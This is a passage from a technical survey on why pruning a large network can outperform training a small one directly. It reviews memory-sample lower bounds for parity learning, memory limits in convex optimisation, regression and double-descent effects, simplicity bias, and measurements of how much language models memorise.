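The theorem depends on the learner never getting the same example again, although, as Raz points out, it can always get a new one that is as good. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) studies learners that can read the data a fixed number of times. It cites an earlier result that with two passes and memory well below n^1.5 bits, a learner needs at least about 2^√n examples.

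Raz's theorem does not apply to a learner that can re-read its examples without limit. *Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Linear Regression with Small Error* (Sharan, Sidford and Valiant, 2019) describes a result by Kong for a learner that can look up any example in a fixed set, any number of times. If the set contains a small multiple of n examples, working memory proportional to n is enough to learn a parity in a reasonable time. The theorem therefore has little bearing on training for many epochs.

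### Short answers that still need a large memory

Pruning produces sparse networks, so problems with sparse answers are especially relevant. In a sparse parity, only ℓ of the n hidden bits are 1. Kol, Raz and Tal proved in *Time-Space Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities* that the learner still needs either memory that grows faster than n or a number of examples that grows faster than any power of n, as long as ℓ grows faster than log n / log log n. The same holds for some familiar types of rule, including small decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions about the input) and rules that depend on only a few input bits.

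*Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (2017) gives a more exact limit. If ℓ is at most n/2, a learner needs either memory of at least order nℓ bits or a number of examples exponential in ℓ. For n = 1,000 and ℓ = 10, 78 bits are enough to specify which ten positions matter, but nℓ is 10,000.

Brown and colleagues also prove a result closer to pruning. Suppose a classifier takes d yes-or-no inputs and adds up weighted products of pairs of them, but only d of the roughly d²/2 products have nonzero weight. The classifier can be written down in about d log d bits. But a learner that goes through the examples once, with close to the minimum number of them, needs about d² bits of memory, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is roughly enough to store one small number for every possible product, including those the final classifier leaves out. With more examples, the learner needs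 less memory, as in their problem with 1,000 groups.

### Regression when an approximate answer will do

Memory matters much less in regression if the answer doesn't have to be exact. The randomised Kaczmarz method stores only the current weights and, after each example, changes them just enough to fit that example. If each input consists of 1,000 independent normal variables and the labels contain no noise, each example removes on average a thousandth of the squared error. The method therefore needs about 28,000 examples to reduce the unsquared error to a millionth of its starting value. Solving the linear equations for the weights directly takes only 1,000 examples but about a thousand times as much memory.

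Sharan and colleagues proved that no method can fully combine the small memory with the small number of examples. To reach a very small error ε, a learner with at most d²/4 bits of memory needs at least on the order of d log log(1/ε) examples, while a learner with about d² log(1/ε) bits needs only d examples. This was the first such result for regression with memory much larger than a single example takes up.

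However, the proved gap is small. Improving the accuracy from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ adds only 1 to log₂ log₂(1/ε). The Kaczmarz method needs about d log(1/ε) examples, and nobody knows whether a method with equally little memory could need fewer. Sharan and colleagues conjecture that the gap is much larger when the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, as real inputs often do. A learner would need either memory of order d² or many times more examples, and this multiple would grow as the variation became more uneven.

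Parity is so much harder because it allows no partial progress. A guessed string with one wrong bit predicts exactly half the labels correctly, no better than chance. In regression, slightly wrong weights give slightly wrong predictions, so the learner can use an example to improve the weights a little and then discard it.

In sparse regression, the trade-off between memory and examples can be mild. The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) describes a method by Steinhardt and Duchi that works when only k of the d inputs matter and the inputs are uncorrelated. It keeps a rough compressed estimate of all the weights and exact values for only k of them at a time. Halving the memory for the rough estimate about doubles the number of examples required. The method resembles dynamic sparse training more than training a dense network and pruning it.

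### A problem with no bad local minima

According to the optimisation explanation, small networks fail because their training reaches dead ends. In *Efficient Convex Optimization Requires Superlinear Memory*, Marsden, Sharan and colleagues (2022) proved that a lack of memory can also slow the search on convex problems, which have no dead ends. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum.

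Marsden and colleagues consider methods that minimize a convex function of d variables using queries, each of which returns the function's value and slope at a chosen point. Gradient descent stores little more than its current position, so its memory is roughly proportional to d, but it needs about 1/ε² queries to get within ε of the minimum. Cutting-plane methods use each slope to rule out part of the space and store a description of what remains. They need only about d log(1/ε) queries, which is far fewer when ε is small, but they store about d² log(1/ε) bits.

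The theorem applies when the allowed error shrinks as some power of 1/d. A method that keeps at most d^(1.25 − δ) bits between queries, with δ between 0 and 0.25, needs at least about d^(1 + 4δ/3) queries, apart from logarithmic factors. With memory proportional to d, a method therefore needs at least about d^1.33 queries, while the best methods need about d. Matching the best methods takes more memory than storing the answer, which is a single point with d coordinates.

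The proof uses a function with a barrier, which is high at every point that isn't almost perpendicular to all of d/2 random vectors. Away from the barrier, the function has a series of slopes that lead to the minimum, and a method discovers them gradually. A query on the barrier reveals only one of the random vectors. A method that can store all the vectors, which takes d²/2 bits, soon learns to avoid the barrier. A method with less memory loses some of the vectors, runs into the barrier again, and needs more queries to rediscover them.

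Unlike in parity learning, the method can query the same point any number of times. With limited memory it still takes longer, because it has to recover information it did not keep. Repeating the training data may therefore not remove every benefit of a large memory.

*Stronger Memory-Query Tradeoffs for Convex Optimization* (Menart, Nikolov and Shamir, 2026) strengthened earlier results by proving that any method with m bits of memory needs at least about d²/√m queries, even if it makes random choices. A method must have close to d² bits to come near the smallest possible number of queries. With memory proportional to d, it needs at least about d^1.5. The paper also proved that methods without random choices need at least about d^1.33 queries if they have less than about d²/log d bits. This threshold is sharp, because an existing method needs only about d queries with slightly more than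 d² bits.

These are worst-case results about methods that must work on every convex function, including ones built to be difficult. Engineers usually choose gradient-based methods because they need little memory, and Sharan and colleagues note that in large-scale learning this saving more than makes up for the extra steps. The memory in the theorems is separate from the d variables, and the method can use it in any way. Widening a network adds memory, but it also changes the function that training minimises, and SGD can use the new weights only by following the gradient.

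### What the limits imply for networks

Raz's theorem applies to single-pass training of any network, but for most networks the limit is too low to matter. With 1,000 inputs, the limit of n²/25 bits is 40,000 bits, or 1,250 weights at 32 bits each. A dense layer with two neurons has more weights than that.

With a million inputs, the limit is 40 billion bits, or 1.25 billion weights. A network with about 10 million weights can compute any parity of those inputs by combining them in pairs, then combining the results, and so on. If the theorem's limit already holds at this size, no training method could find the right weights for this network in one pass over a realistic number of examples. So some problems have answers that a small network can represent but can't learn. A larger network would have enough memory, but the theorem doesn't show that SGD would use it well.

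*Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) studies learners that can change only a limited part of their memory in response to each example. A learner that can change fewer than about n/24 bits, chosen in advance, needs exponentially many examples to learn parities of n bits, even if its total memory is unlimited. Each example gives an equation containing n random bits, and the learner can't save it by changing so few bits of memory. The result covers versions of SGD that update only a few weights per step. It doesn't cover ordinary SGD, which updates nearly all of them. With 1,000 inputs, changing two 32-bit weights exceeds the limit.

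### A network that uses its weights as memory

Two years later, the same researchers showed that SGD can in principle use weights as a general-purpose memory. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, considered any learning problem that some algorithm can solve with a reasonable amount of time and data (at most a fixed power of n). They proved that one can build a network of reasonable size, without knowing the particular function to learn, which SGD then trains to almost the same accuracy as the algorithm. The network has two main parts:

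- The memory part has a weight for each bit, and the sign of the weight shows whether the bit is 0 or 1. Control neurons decide whether the gradient can reach the weight. If it can, and the network's output is wrong, the learning rate is exactly right for one step of SGD to flip the sign.
- The computing part carries out the algorithm. It reads the current example and the stored bits, works out which bits should change, and sets the control neurons. Its own neurons always operate where their response is flat, so their gradients are zero and training never alters them.

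SGD changes nothing when the output is right, so the network has to make mistakes to store anything. While collecting examples, it guesses each label at random and outputs the opposite. If the guess was right, the output is wrong, and SGD stores the example with its correct label. Otherwise nothing changes, so the network stores about half the examples it could use.

For parities, Abbe and Sandon's network uses n(n + 1) bits to store examples and a few more as a counter. With n = 100, the examples take up 10,100 bits, about as much memory as ordinary Gaussian elimination uses. After about 200 examples, the network has enough equations to work out the label of any new string.

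This proves that SGD can store examples in the weights until they become useful, but not that ordinary networks do so. Abbe and Sandon call their choices "in many ways unreasonable". Nobody uses their neurons' response function in practice, they set the learning rate so high that training keeps overshooting, and running the algorithm directly would be far more efficient. They also choose the starting weights carefully, whereas engineers normally start from random ones.

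Batch size affects whether this kind of storage can work. When a step averages the gradients of b examples, each example contributes only a share of 1/b, and rounding can erase it. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that SGD can still imitate any learning algorithm if the rounding unit ρ is smaller than 1/(8b). For a batch of 1,000, about 13 bits of precision are enough. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can learn only what can be learned from approximate averages over the data, which excludes parities.

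### What ordinary SGD does with difficult problems

The most relevant recent work, Barzilai and Shamir's *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026), makes it less likely that ordinary SGD uses its weights in this way on parity-like problems. Barzilai and Shamir call the network in the 2020 construction "highly synthetic" and analyse standard SGD on more natural networks. Earlier proofs that SGD fails on such problems mostly assumed extra noise or a modified algorithm, but theirs needs only conditions on the data and on how much the gradients vary. They study functions that depend on a few directions in a high-dimensional input space, so a network has to find those directions to do well.

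Standard SGD provably can't train two-layer networks to learn certain periodic functions, a continuous version of parities, unless the number of examples grows faster than any power of the number of inputs. Training fails because the loss is so flat that random variation between examples drowns out the useful part of the gradient, not because of local minima or a shortage of memory.

Their explanation starts from the same kind of sum as Irie and colleagues' formula, in which SGD adds a multiple of each training input to a neuron's weights. If the useful signal is weak, these multiples are close to random, and the weights drift without turning towards the directions that matter.

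*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about sparse parities for a restricted form of SGD whose only information about each example is a few bits of its gradient.

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) proves that ordinary networks can learn sparse parities at a range of widths, and that wider networks can do so with fewer examples. This resembles the trade-off between memory and examples in Raz's theorem, but it may instead arise because wider networks start with more random neurons.

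Most practical tasks are also much less demanding than parities. Abbe and Sandon (2018) give the example of recognising objects in photographs. The objects are related to whether the picture was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to pick up something like the colour of that pixel, and SGD can improve from there. When such partial progress is possible, a learner has less need to store whole examples. No theorem yet shows whether ordinary SGD on such data also stores details that have no immediate use, or whether a larger network benefits from them.

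## The estimation explanation: large first can win even when optimisation is easy

A small model can lose to a pruned large one even when training can't get stuck at a poor solution and all the data stay in memory. Linear regression is the clearest case. Its squared error is a convex function of the weights, so a program can solve for the best fit exactly, whether the model is large or small. Some convex problems are slow to solve with little memory, but here the program can store everything it needs. If fitting a large regression and then pruning it still gives a better small model, the reason must be statistical.

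### Keeping ten features out of thirty

Suppose a label y is a weighted sum of 30 features plus noise:

y = w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀x₃₀ + noise

The features are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise has variance 0.1. An engineer has 100 examples and wants a model that uses only the first ten features, perhaps because the others are expensive to measure. The other 20 features together contribute 1 to the label's variance.

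The engineer can fit 10 weights directly, or fit all 30 and then delete the last 20. Because the features are independent, the ideal values of the first 10 weights are the same either way. The two methods differ only in how accurately they estimate those values.

With a single feature x, the least-squares weight is Σxy / Σx². If y = wx + e, where e is everything the model leaves out, this equals w + Σxe / Σx². For given values of x, its variance is v / Σx², where v is the variance of e. With p features, the fit can learn each weight only from the part of that feature that the other p − 1 can't reproduce. In n examples, that part has n − p + 1 independent directions, so its squared length is a sum of n − p + 1 squared normal variables. The average reciprocal of such a sum is 1/(n − p − 1), which gives

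variance per weight = v / (n − p − 1)

A model with all 30 features leaves out only the noise, so v is 0.1. A model with only ten also leaves out the signal from the other 20, so v is 1.1.

| | Fit 10 | Fit 30, then delete 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance per weight | 1.1/89 = 0.0124 | 0.1/69 = 0.0014 |
| Error from the ten estimated weights | 0.124 | 0.014 |
| Error from omitted features and noise | 1.1 | 1.1 |
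| Total squared error on new examples | 1.224 | 1.114 |

Fitting all 30 features cuts the variance of the ten weights by a factor of more than eight. But the total error falls by only 9 per cent, because most of it comes from the 20 useful features that both small models leave out. The benefit also depends on having few examples. With 10,000, the two models' total errors would differ by only about 0.001.

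Fitting more features lowers the divisor from 89 to 69, so it helps only if the variance of the omitted signal is more than 20/69, or 0.29, times the noise variance. If the other 20 features contributed a variance of only 0.02, the engineer would do better to fit ten from the start.

### How this differs from easier search and delayed relevance

The extra weights help because they account for signal that would otherwise act as noise. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ exactly, and we have two examples, (1, 1) with y = 2 and (2, −1) with y = 1. Fitting x₁ alone gives a weight of 4/5, which is wrong because it includes some of the effect of x₂. Fitting both features gives weights of exactly 1 and 1, and deleting the second weight leaves the first correct. Chang and colleagues call this a "denoising-like effect".

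Easier search can't explain the result, because both fits are the best possible for their size. Delayed relevance can't explain it either, since the program has all the examples at once and the engineer knows from the start which features to keep.

In both the estimation and storage explanations, the extra parameters hold information about the training data that improves the final model, even though the final model doesn't contain those parameters. In regression, however, this information is useful immediately.

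The two explanations are less distinct when training with SGD, because unexplained signal disturbs the weights at every step. Suppose a model that uses only x₁ already has the right weight, 1. On the example (2, −1), it predicts 2 instead of 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, SGD moves the weight to 0.8. A model with both correct weights makes no error, so its weights don't change.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that such disturbances make small networks forget rare tasks. They trained networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some much rarer than others. In their theory, a network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength. Suppose one task makes up 95 per cent of the data and another 5 per cent, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and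 so on. The common task's four strongest features have utilities from 0.95 down to 0.059, while the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore keeps none of the rare task's features.

Huang and colleagues also proved that the updates from common tasks become weak once the network has explained most of their signal. In one experiment, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time while keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task each time it appeared, but lost it before the next. Wider networks kept more of it and built on it. Similarly, among language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned rare, complex tasks that the researchers had added to the training text. The larger models' updates for different tasks also interfered less with each other.

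This supports part of the storage explanation, since the larger networks keep traces of early examples until later ones arrive. But Huang and colleagues didn't shrink their networks afterwards. In their regression model, the narrow network with the lowest average loss keeps the common features, so pruning to that width could preserve the rare task only by dropping a common feature that reduces average loss more. The mechanism would help most when engineers want a small model just for the rare task.

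### More features than examples

In the example with 30 features, the 100 examples determine every weight. Chang and colleagues mainly study the over-parameterised case, with more features than examples. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution.

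Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact expected error for independent normal features. If the fitted features contribute a variance of S to the label and v is again the variance of everything else, the squared error on new examples is

v · (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) if p ≤ n − 2

S · (1 − n/p) + v · (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) if p ≥ n + 2

The new term, S · (1 − n/p), appears because the minimum-norm solution makes the weights too small. On average it recovers only a share n/p of each one. In one of their examples there are 40 training examples and 100 features, which together contribute a variance of 1, and the noise has variance 0.04. If the experimenter chooses at random which features to fit, the formulas give these errors:

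| Features fitted | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

The error rises until there are about as many features as examples, then falls again. When the two numbers are equal, only one set of weights fits the data perfectly, and those weights often have to be huge to match the noise. With more features, there are many perfect fits, and some have small weights. In many models the error also falls before it rises, so researchers call the pattern double descent.

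Chang and colleagues found a similar curve for pruned models when they fixed the final number of features and varied how many they fitted before pruning. The ratios in their main case correspond to 1,000 features, 300 training examples and a final model that keeps 100 features. Each of the 100 strong features contributes 25 times as much variance to the label as each of the 900 weak ones, and the experimenter knows which features are strong.

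The result depends on whether the strong features are strong because they have larger weights or because they have the same weights but vary more. The table shows the results of applying Chang and colleagues' formulas to labels without noise, scaled so that no model limited to the strong features can have an error below 0.9.

| | Strong features have larger weights | Strong features vary more |
|---|---|---|
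| Fit only the 100 strong features | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Fit all 1,000, then keep the 100 strong ones | 2.20 | 1.19 |

When all features vary equally, the minimum-norm solution recovers only 30 per cent of every weight, and fitting the small model directly works much better. When the strong features vary more than the others, the solution relies on them, because a smaller weight produces the same change in the prediction. It then recovers about 88 per cent of each strong weight, and fitting all the features first gives the better small model.

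In this second case, Chang and colleagues also got a better result without knowing which features were strong. To decide which weights to prune, they ranked each one by its size multiplied by how much its feature varied, which worked better than ranking by size alone.

### When retraining removes the benefit

In regression with independent features, retraining after pruning removes the benefit. If the engineer in the first example refits the ten remaining weights to the same 100 examples, the result is the same model as fitting only those ten features from the start, with a variance of 0.0124 per weight. The large model then contributes only its choice of features, as a mask does.

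When features are correlated, retraining can be essential. Suppose ten features are exact copies and the label depends on their shared value. The minimum-norm solution splits the weight equally among them, so a model pruned to one copy predicts only a tenth of the signal. Retraining makes that copy's weight ten times as large and restores the prediction. Chang and colleagues proved a general version of this result for perfectly correlated features.

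They also tested a case closer to a neural network. Each feature was a ReLU neuron with random, fixed input weights, and training adjusted only the output weights. They used 200 examples and kept 20, 40 or 80 neurons. The error after pruning and retraining was lowest when they started with far more neurons than examples. Since retraining refits the remaining weights, the benefit in this case comes from having more neurons to choose from, as in Ye and colleagues' work on selecting neurons from a large network.

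Finally, Chang and colleagues pruned ResNet-20 image classifiers of different widths to about 28,000, 70,000 or 109,000 weights and retrained them on CIFAR-10. For each final size, test error was lowest when they started with a wide network. This agrees with the regression results but doesn't confirm the estimation explanation, because easier optimisation or a better choice of connections could produce the same result.

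Distillation can preserve the more accurate weights, but only with new inputs. Suppose the 30-feature model, as teacher, labels the same 100 examples for a ten-feature student. Least squares then gives the student the same weights it would have learned from the original labels. If the teacher labels a very large number of new inputs instead, the student's weights approach the teacher's first ten. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) shows that in over-parameterised regression, a teacher's labels can be better for the student than the true ones, and that it sometimes helps if the teacher omits weak features. However, this doesn't improve the rate at which error falls as the amount of data grows.

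### A preference for simple solutions

Choosing the minimum-norm solution is one way of preferring some models over others that fit the data equally well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that large networks generalise well because they combine flexibility with a preference for simple solutions. A polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵ can do the same if training penalises the higher powers more heavily. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses the higher powers only when the data require them. In Wilson's tests, it did at least as well as a quadratic or an unpenalised polynomial of the same order at every dataset size.

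A standard theorem links simplicity to generalisation. If one can describe a trained classifier in K bits, using a code chosen before seeing the n training examples, then with 95 per cent probability its error rate on new examples exceeds its training error by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples, the limit is about 8 percentage points for a 1,000-bit description and 26 for a 10,000-bit one. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a large network can have a strong guarantee if it has a short description.

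Wilson also argues that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. One possible reason is that adding parameters greatly increases the volume of flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Training is then more likely to end in a flat region, and solutions there have shorter descriptions because their weights can be specified less precisely. Wilson calls the full explanation an open question.

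Until recently, measurements of description length didn't clearly support this view. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reported that its guarantees still favoured models with fewer parameters, even though larger ones tended to generalise better. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that larger language models lose less accuracy when each weight is stored in a fixed, small number of bits.

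The most direct evidence comes from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. They train a student network on text it generates itself, while a teacher picks which samples it learns from. Anyone with the student's starting weights and a record of these choices can repeat the training and rebuild the student exactly, so the record serves as a description of the student. For a given loss, larger students had shorter descriptions, even as the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold.

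A network with a short description can still be large, because rebuilding the student means training it again with all its parameters. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models compress better partly because rebuilding them uses more computation. Their result supports the idea that larger networks learn simpler functions, but it doesn't show that pruning can turn those functions into small networks.

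A preference for simplicity can also favour misleading shortcuts when data are scarce, as Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) show in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. More data can make a more complex but more reliable feature worth its longer description.

### Separating longer training from fewer weights

Pruning usually adds training time as well as removing weights. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, separated the two effects in image classifiers. They repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights and retrained the network. For comparison, they gave unpruned networks the same extra training and trained narrower networks for the usual time.

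On the original datasets, the dense networks with extra training matched or beat the best pruned ones, so any accuracy gains from pruning there came from the longer training.

Pruning greatly reduced test error when some of the training labels were wrong. Jin and colleagues randomly changed 15, 30 or 60 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that pruned VGG-16 networks had test errors 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points lower than networks given ordinary dense training. Dense networks given extra training still had test errors 3.6 to 34.2 points higher than the pruned ones. The dense network had fitted the wrong labels almost as well as the right ones. Its average loss on the two differed by only 0.03 to 0.13, compared with 1.38 to 2.97 for the best pruned networks.

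Here the extra weights memorise errors, and removing those weights improves predictions, whereas in the regression example they help by absorbing useful signal. Narrower networks gained most of the benefit of pruning without being pruned, and for VGG-16 they came within 1.5 to 1.8 points of the pruned networks. On the original labels, the narrower networks did worse than the pruned ones on four of five tasks, but they also trained for much less time, so these comparisons don't show that starting large was necessary.

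Moderate pruning may not stop a network from memorising errors. *Sparse Double Descent* (2022) reports that removing weights can make overfitting worse at some levels of sparsity.

### What may not carry over to deep networks

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. They add that it should disappear with suitable regularisation, which includes common practices such as stopping training early. *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) does report it in two kinds of language model. But even if double descent were absent, that wouldn't rule out the estimation explanation, because the example with 30 features doesn't need it.

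A bigger difference is that many large language models aren't over-parameterised relative to their training data, as Wilson notes. The case with more examples than features is therefore more relevant to them, and in that case the benefit shrinks as the amount of data grows.

Networks also learn their features during training, whereas regression starts with a fixed list. *MINAR* (2026) examined a network that learned a standard method for finding shortest paths. A working circuit appeared early but was much larger than the final one. The extra parameters were a necessary part of the circuit at that stage, and further training with a penalty on large weights made it smaller. In the regression example, by contrast, the extra weights improve the estimates of the other weights but never substitute for those weights.

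It is also unclear how much of the benefit survives retraining in a network. Refitting a small regression gives the same weights wherever it starts, but a network has many possible solutions, so brief retraining might keep it close to the better weights it inherited. Xu and colleagues' results fit this account. Their pruned language models beat small models trained on the same amount of data, but by less as the data increased. The lead would also shrink, though, if the small models needed more steps to find good weights.

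## Whether networks store information and use it later

In the regression example, the extra weights help immediately. That isn't enough to support the storage explanation, which requires that networks hold information that isn't needed for their current outputs, that larger networks hold more of it, and that later learning uses it. The evidence is strongest for the first requirement and weakest for the third.

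### Different weights, same outputs

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still learn differently. Suppose two tiny networks each multiply their input by a and then by b. The first has a = 2 and b = 3, and the second has a = 1 and b = 6, so both multiply the input by 6. If the input is 1 and the right answer is 7, one step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 raises the first network's output to 6.13 and the second's to 6.37.

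Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, studied such hidden differences in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their activity back in at each step. Their simplest networks have four lists of weights, one for the input, one for the output and two for the feedback. Ten numbers summarise these lists: the size of each and the overlap between each pair. In a linear network, four of the overlaps determine the output. The other six numbers are "loss-invisible", meaning that they don't affect the present loss but do affect how the weights change when training continues.

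These invisible numbers don't always record past training. Ger and Barak trained a linear network on one task, then on a second, then on the first again. With plain gradient descent in very small steps, all ten numbers returned exactly to their earlier values, so they held no record of the second task. We can see why in the tiny network, where very small steps keep a² − b² constant during training. If it starts at 4 − 9 = −5, the only positive weights with a product of 6 are a = 2 and b = 3, so the weights return to these values whenever the product returns to 6. Adding noise to the labels or using the Adam optimiser breaks this constraint.

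The constraint also fails in nonlinear networks, where three of the ten numbers remain invisible. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of these networks, each pair with identical starting weights. One network in each pair first learned to hold a value until the next signal arrived, while the other first learned to add up its input over time. All the networks then learned the same third task and ended with the same outputs. Ger and Barak added a little noise to the ten numbers and trained a simple classifier to predict which task each network had learned first. The classifier succeeded using the invisible numbers but did no better than chance using the visible ones.

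Training can therefore leave a record that has no effect on the loss. But the classifier recovered only one bit about each network, whereas the storage explanation concerns details of many examples. Ger and Barak also ran this test on equations for the ten numbers, which describe networks with very many neurons, not on full networks.

### Writing a memory into a finished network

Researchers can also put information into a network after training. In *Cyclic perturbations encode memories in trained neural networks without loss of performance*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of ten neurons to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They kept the 41 that fitted the training images almost perfectly and stored a number in each.

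To store the number 0.001 in a network, researchers raised every weight by 0.000025, let gradient descent bring the loss back down if it had risen, and repeated this until they had raised the weights by 0.001 in total. They then lowered the weights in the same way. If the loss stays at zero throughout this cycle, the network returns to its starting point. Otherwise, gradient descent moves it somewhere slightly different. After enough cycles, the network reaches a point to which it returns after every further cycle of that size.

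Kerr Winter and Janssen read the number by putting copies of the network through single cycles of different sizes. The weights returned to their starting values after cycles of up to 0.001 and began to shift after larger ones. A second number, 0.0005, was readable at first but faded after about 140 cycles. When they added specially designed noise to the loss during writing, both numbers were still readable after 360 cycles. The networks' loss on new images did not discernibly change.

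So even a network with a few hundred weights can store information unrelated to its task. However, an outside procedure wrote this information, and the networks never used it to learn anything. Kerr Winter and Janssen also leave open how the capacity for such memories grows with network size.

### How much a larger network can hold

The best measurements of how capacity varies with model size come from language models. Morris and colleagues obtained their figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from. Each string has 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so recording it takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If someone with access to the trained model needs only 100 more bits to reconstruct a string, the model has stored 604 bits of it. Training on more strings raises the total stored until the model reaches its capacity.

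The most information a model can store grows almost in proportion to its size. A model with 1.06 million parameters stored 3.75 million bits, and one with 6.86 million stored 25.1 million bits. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when they see each fact 1,000 times in training. It also found that capacity depends mostly on how many parameters a model has, even if it uses few of them at a time. Some models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. With 32 experts, such models used 8.8 per cent of their parameters for each prediction, but their capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of models of the same size that use all their parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge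 Probes* (2026) gives a range of estimates from 2 to 4 bits per parameter and cites work in which the number of facts a model can store grows linearly with its size.

All these figures come from training that repeats the data many times, but storage should matter most when each example appears once. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so even in their largest dataset, of 8 million strings, each string appeared about 256 times. That still wasn't enough to fill the model they examined most closely, which stored only a little over half as much from this dataset as from smaller ones.

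*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found a similar limit for adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers train while leaving a finished model unchanged. One adapter, attached to a model with half a billion parameters, learned the general statistics of random text, which reduced the number of bits needed to record an unseen string from 1,068 to about 840. But after 16,000 steps on the largest dataset, every training string still needed at least 704 bits, the threshold below which any of its information would count as stored. A network's capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much it retains from seeing something once.

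### What remains after one exposure

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) measured this more directly. They took language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, trained them once on a held-out set of text, and then resumed ordinary training without it. At intervals they checked how often each model correctly predicted the next token of the held-out text. The share of correct predictions fell quickly at first and then levelled off, at a higher value in larger models.

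The storage explanation predicts this, but the measure counts every correct guess, however the model arrived at it. A larger model also predicts more tokens correctly in text it has never seen, so some of its advantage may come from general skill rather than traces of the held-out text.

Tirumala and colleagues also found that a model with 355 million parameters memorised nouns and numbers noticeably faster than verbs and adjectives. This is more encouraging for the museum example, in which a model has to keep names and numbers. The researchers suggest that nouns and numbers help to identify a particular passage. Consistent with this, a model memorised its training text faster when they put a unique label in front of every example.

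Other models have forgotten much more. *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) taught vanilla language models one type of fact at a time and found that they mostly forgot the earlier types when they learned a new one. Repeating the sequence didn't help.

Huang and colleagues' experiments give better evidence about size, because their wider networks retained more skill at a rare task while it was withheld from training. But the networks had already been trained to do that task, and the storage explanation also requires networks to keep details that have not yet been useful.

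### Whether trained networks have room to spare

The explanation that a large network helps because it has spare room depends on that room existing, which is disputed for language models. One argument is that a well-trained model has little spare room, because it can almost always predict text better by learning another pattern or memorising another fact, so training will put any free parameters to use. On this view, models that seem easy to prune were either poorly trained or lost more in pruning than the tests revealed. The opposing argument is that a model may contain a lot of redundancy spread across many weights, so that deleting single weights does damage even though a better method could compress the model.

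The capacity figures favour the first argument. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold only about 3.6 gigabytes, far less than the text it is trained on. When they trained models on real text, models given larger datasets memorised more about particular passages until they reached capacity. With still more data, the models memorised less about individual passages and learned more general patterns. Storing a detail with no present use would therefore leave less room for information that lowers the loss now.

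Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, tested whether image classifiers leave extra weights idle. They trained networks of different widths, then deleted the smallest weights in each layer without retraining, until accuracy had dropped by 5 per cent. They called the remaining weights the core. For fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, their average results imply these core sizes:

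| Width, relative to the standard network | Weights | Share in the core | Weights in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24,000 | 71% | 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 126,000 | 51% | 64,000 |
| 1 | 266,000 | 43% | 115,000 |
| 2 | 592,000 | 39% | 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32% | 622,000 |

The core of the widest network had more than five times as many weights as it would have had if widening only added idle weights. In that case, it would still have had about 115,000, or 6 per cent of the total. Schoots and colleagues stopped training all these networks at the same loss, so a better fit to the task doesn't explain the larger core. In residual networks, the core's share of the weights hardly changed when they doubled the width.

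A larger core doesn't necessarily hold more information, since a wide network may spread the same function over more weights. Retraining would also have made it possible to remove many more weights, as it did for Han and colleagues. The experiment is therefore evidence that a wide network's weights aren't idle, but the network could still be highly compressible.

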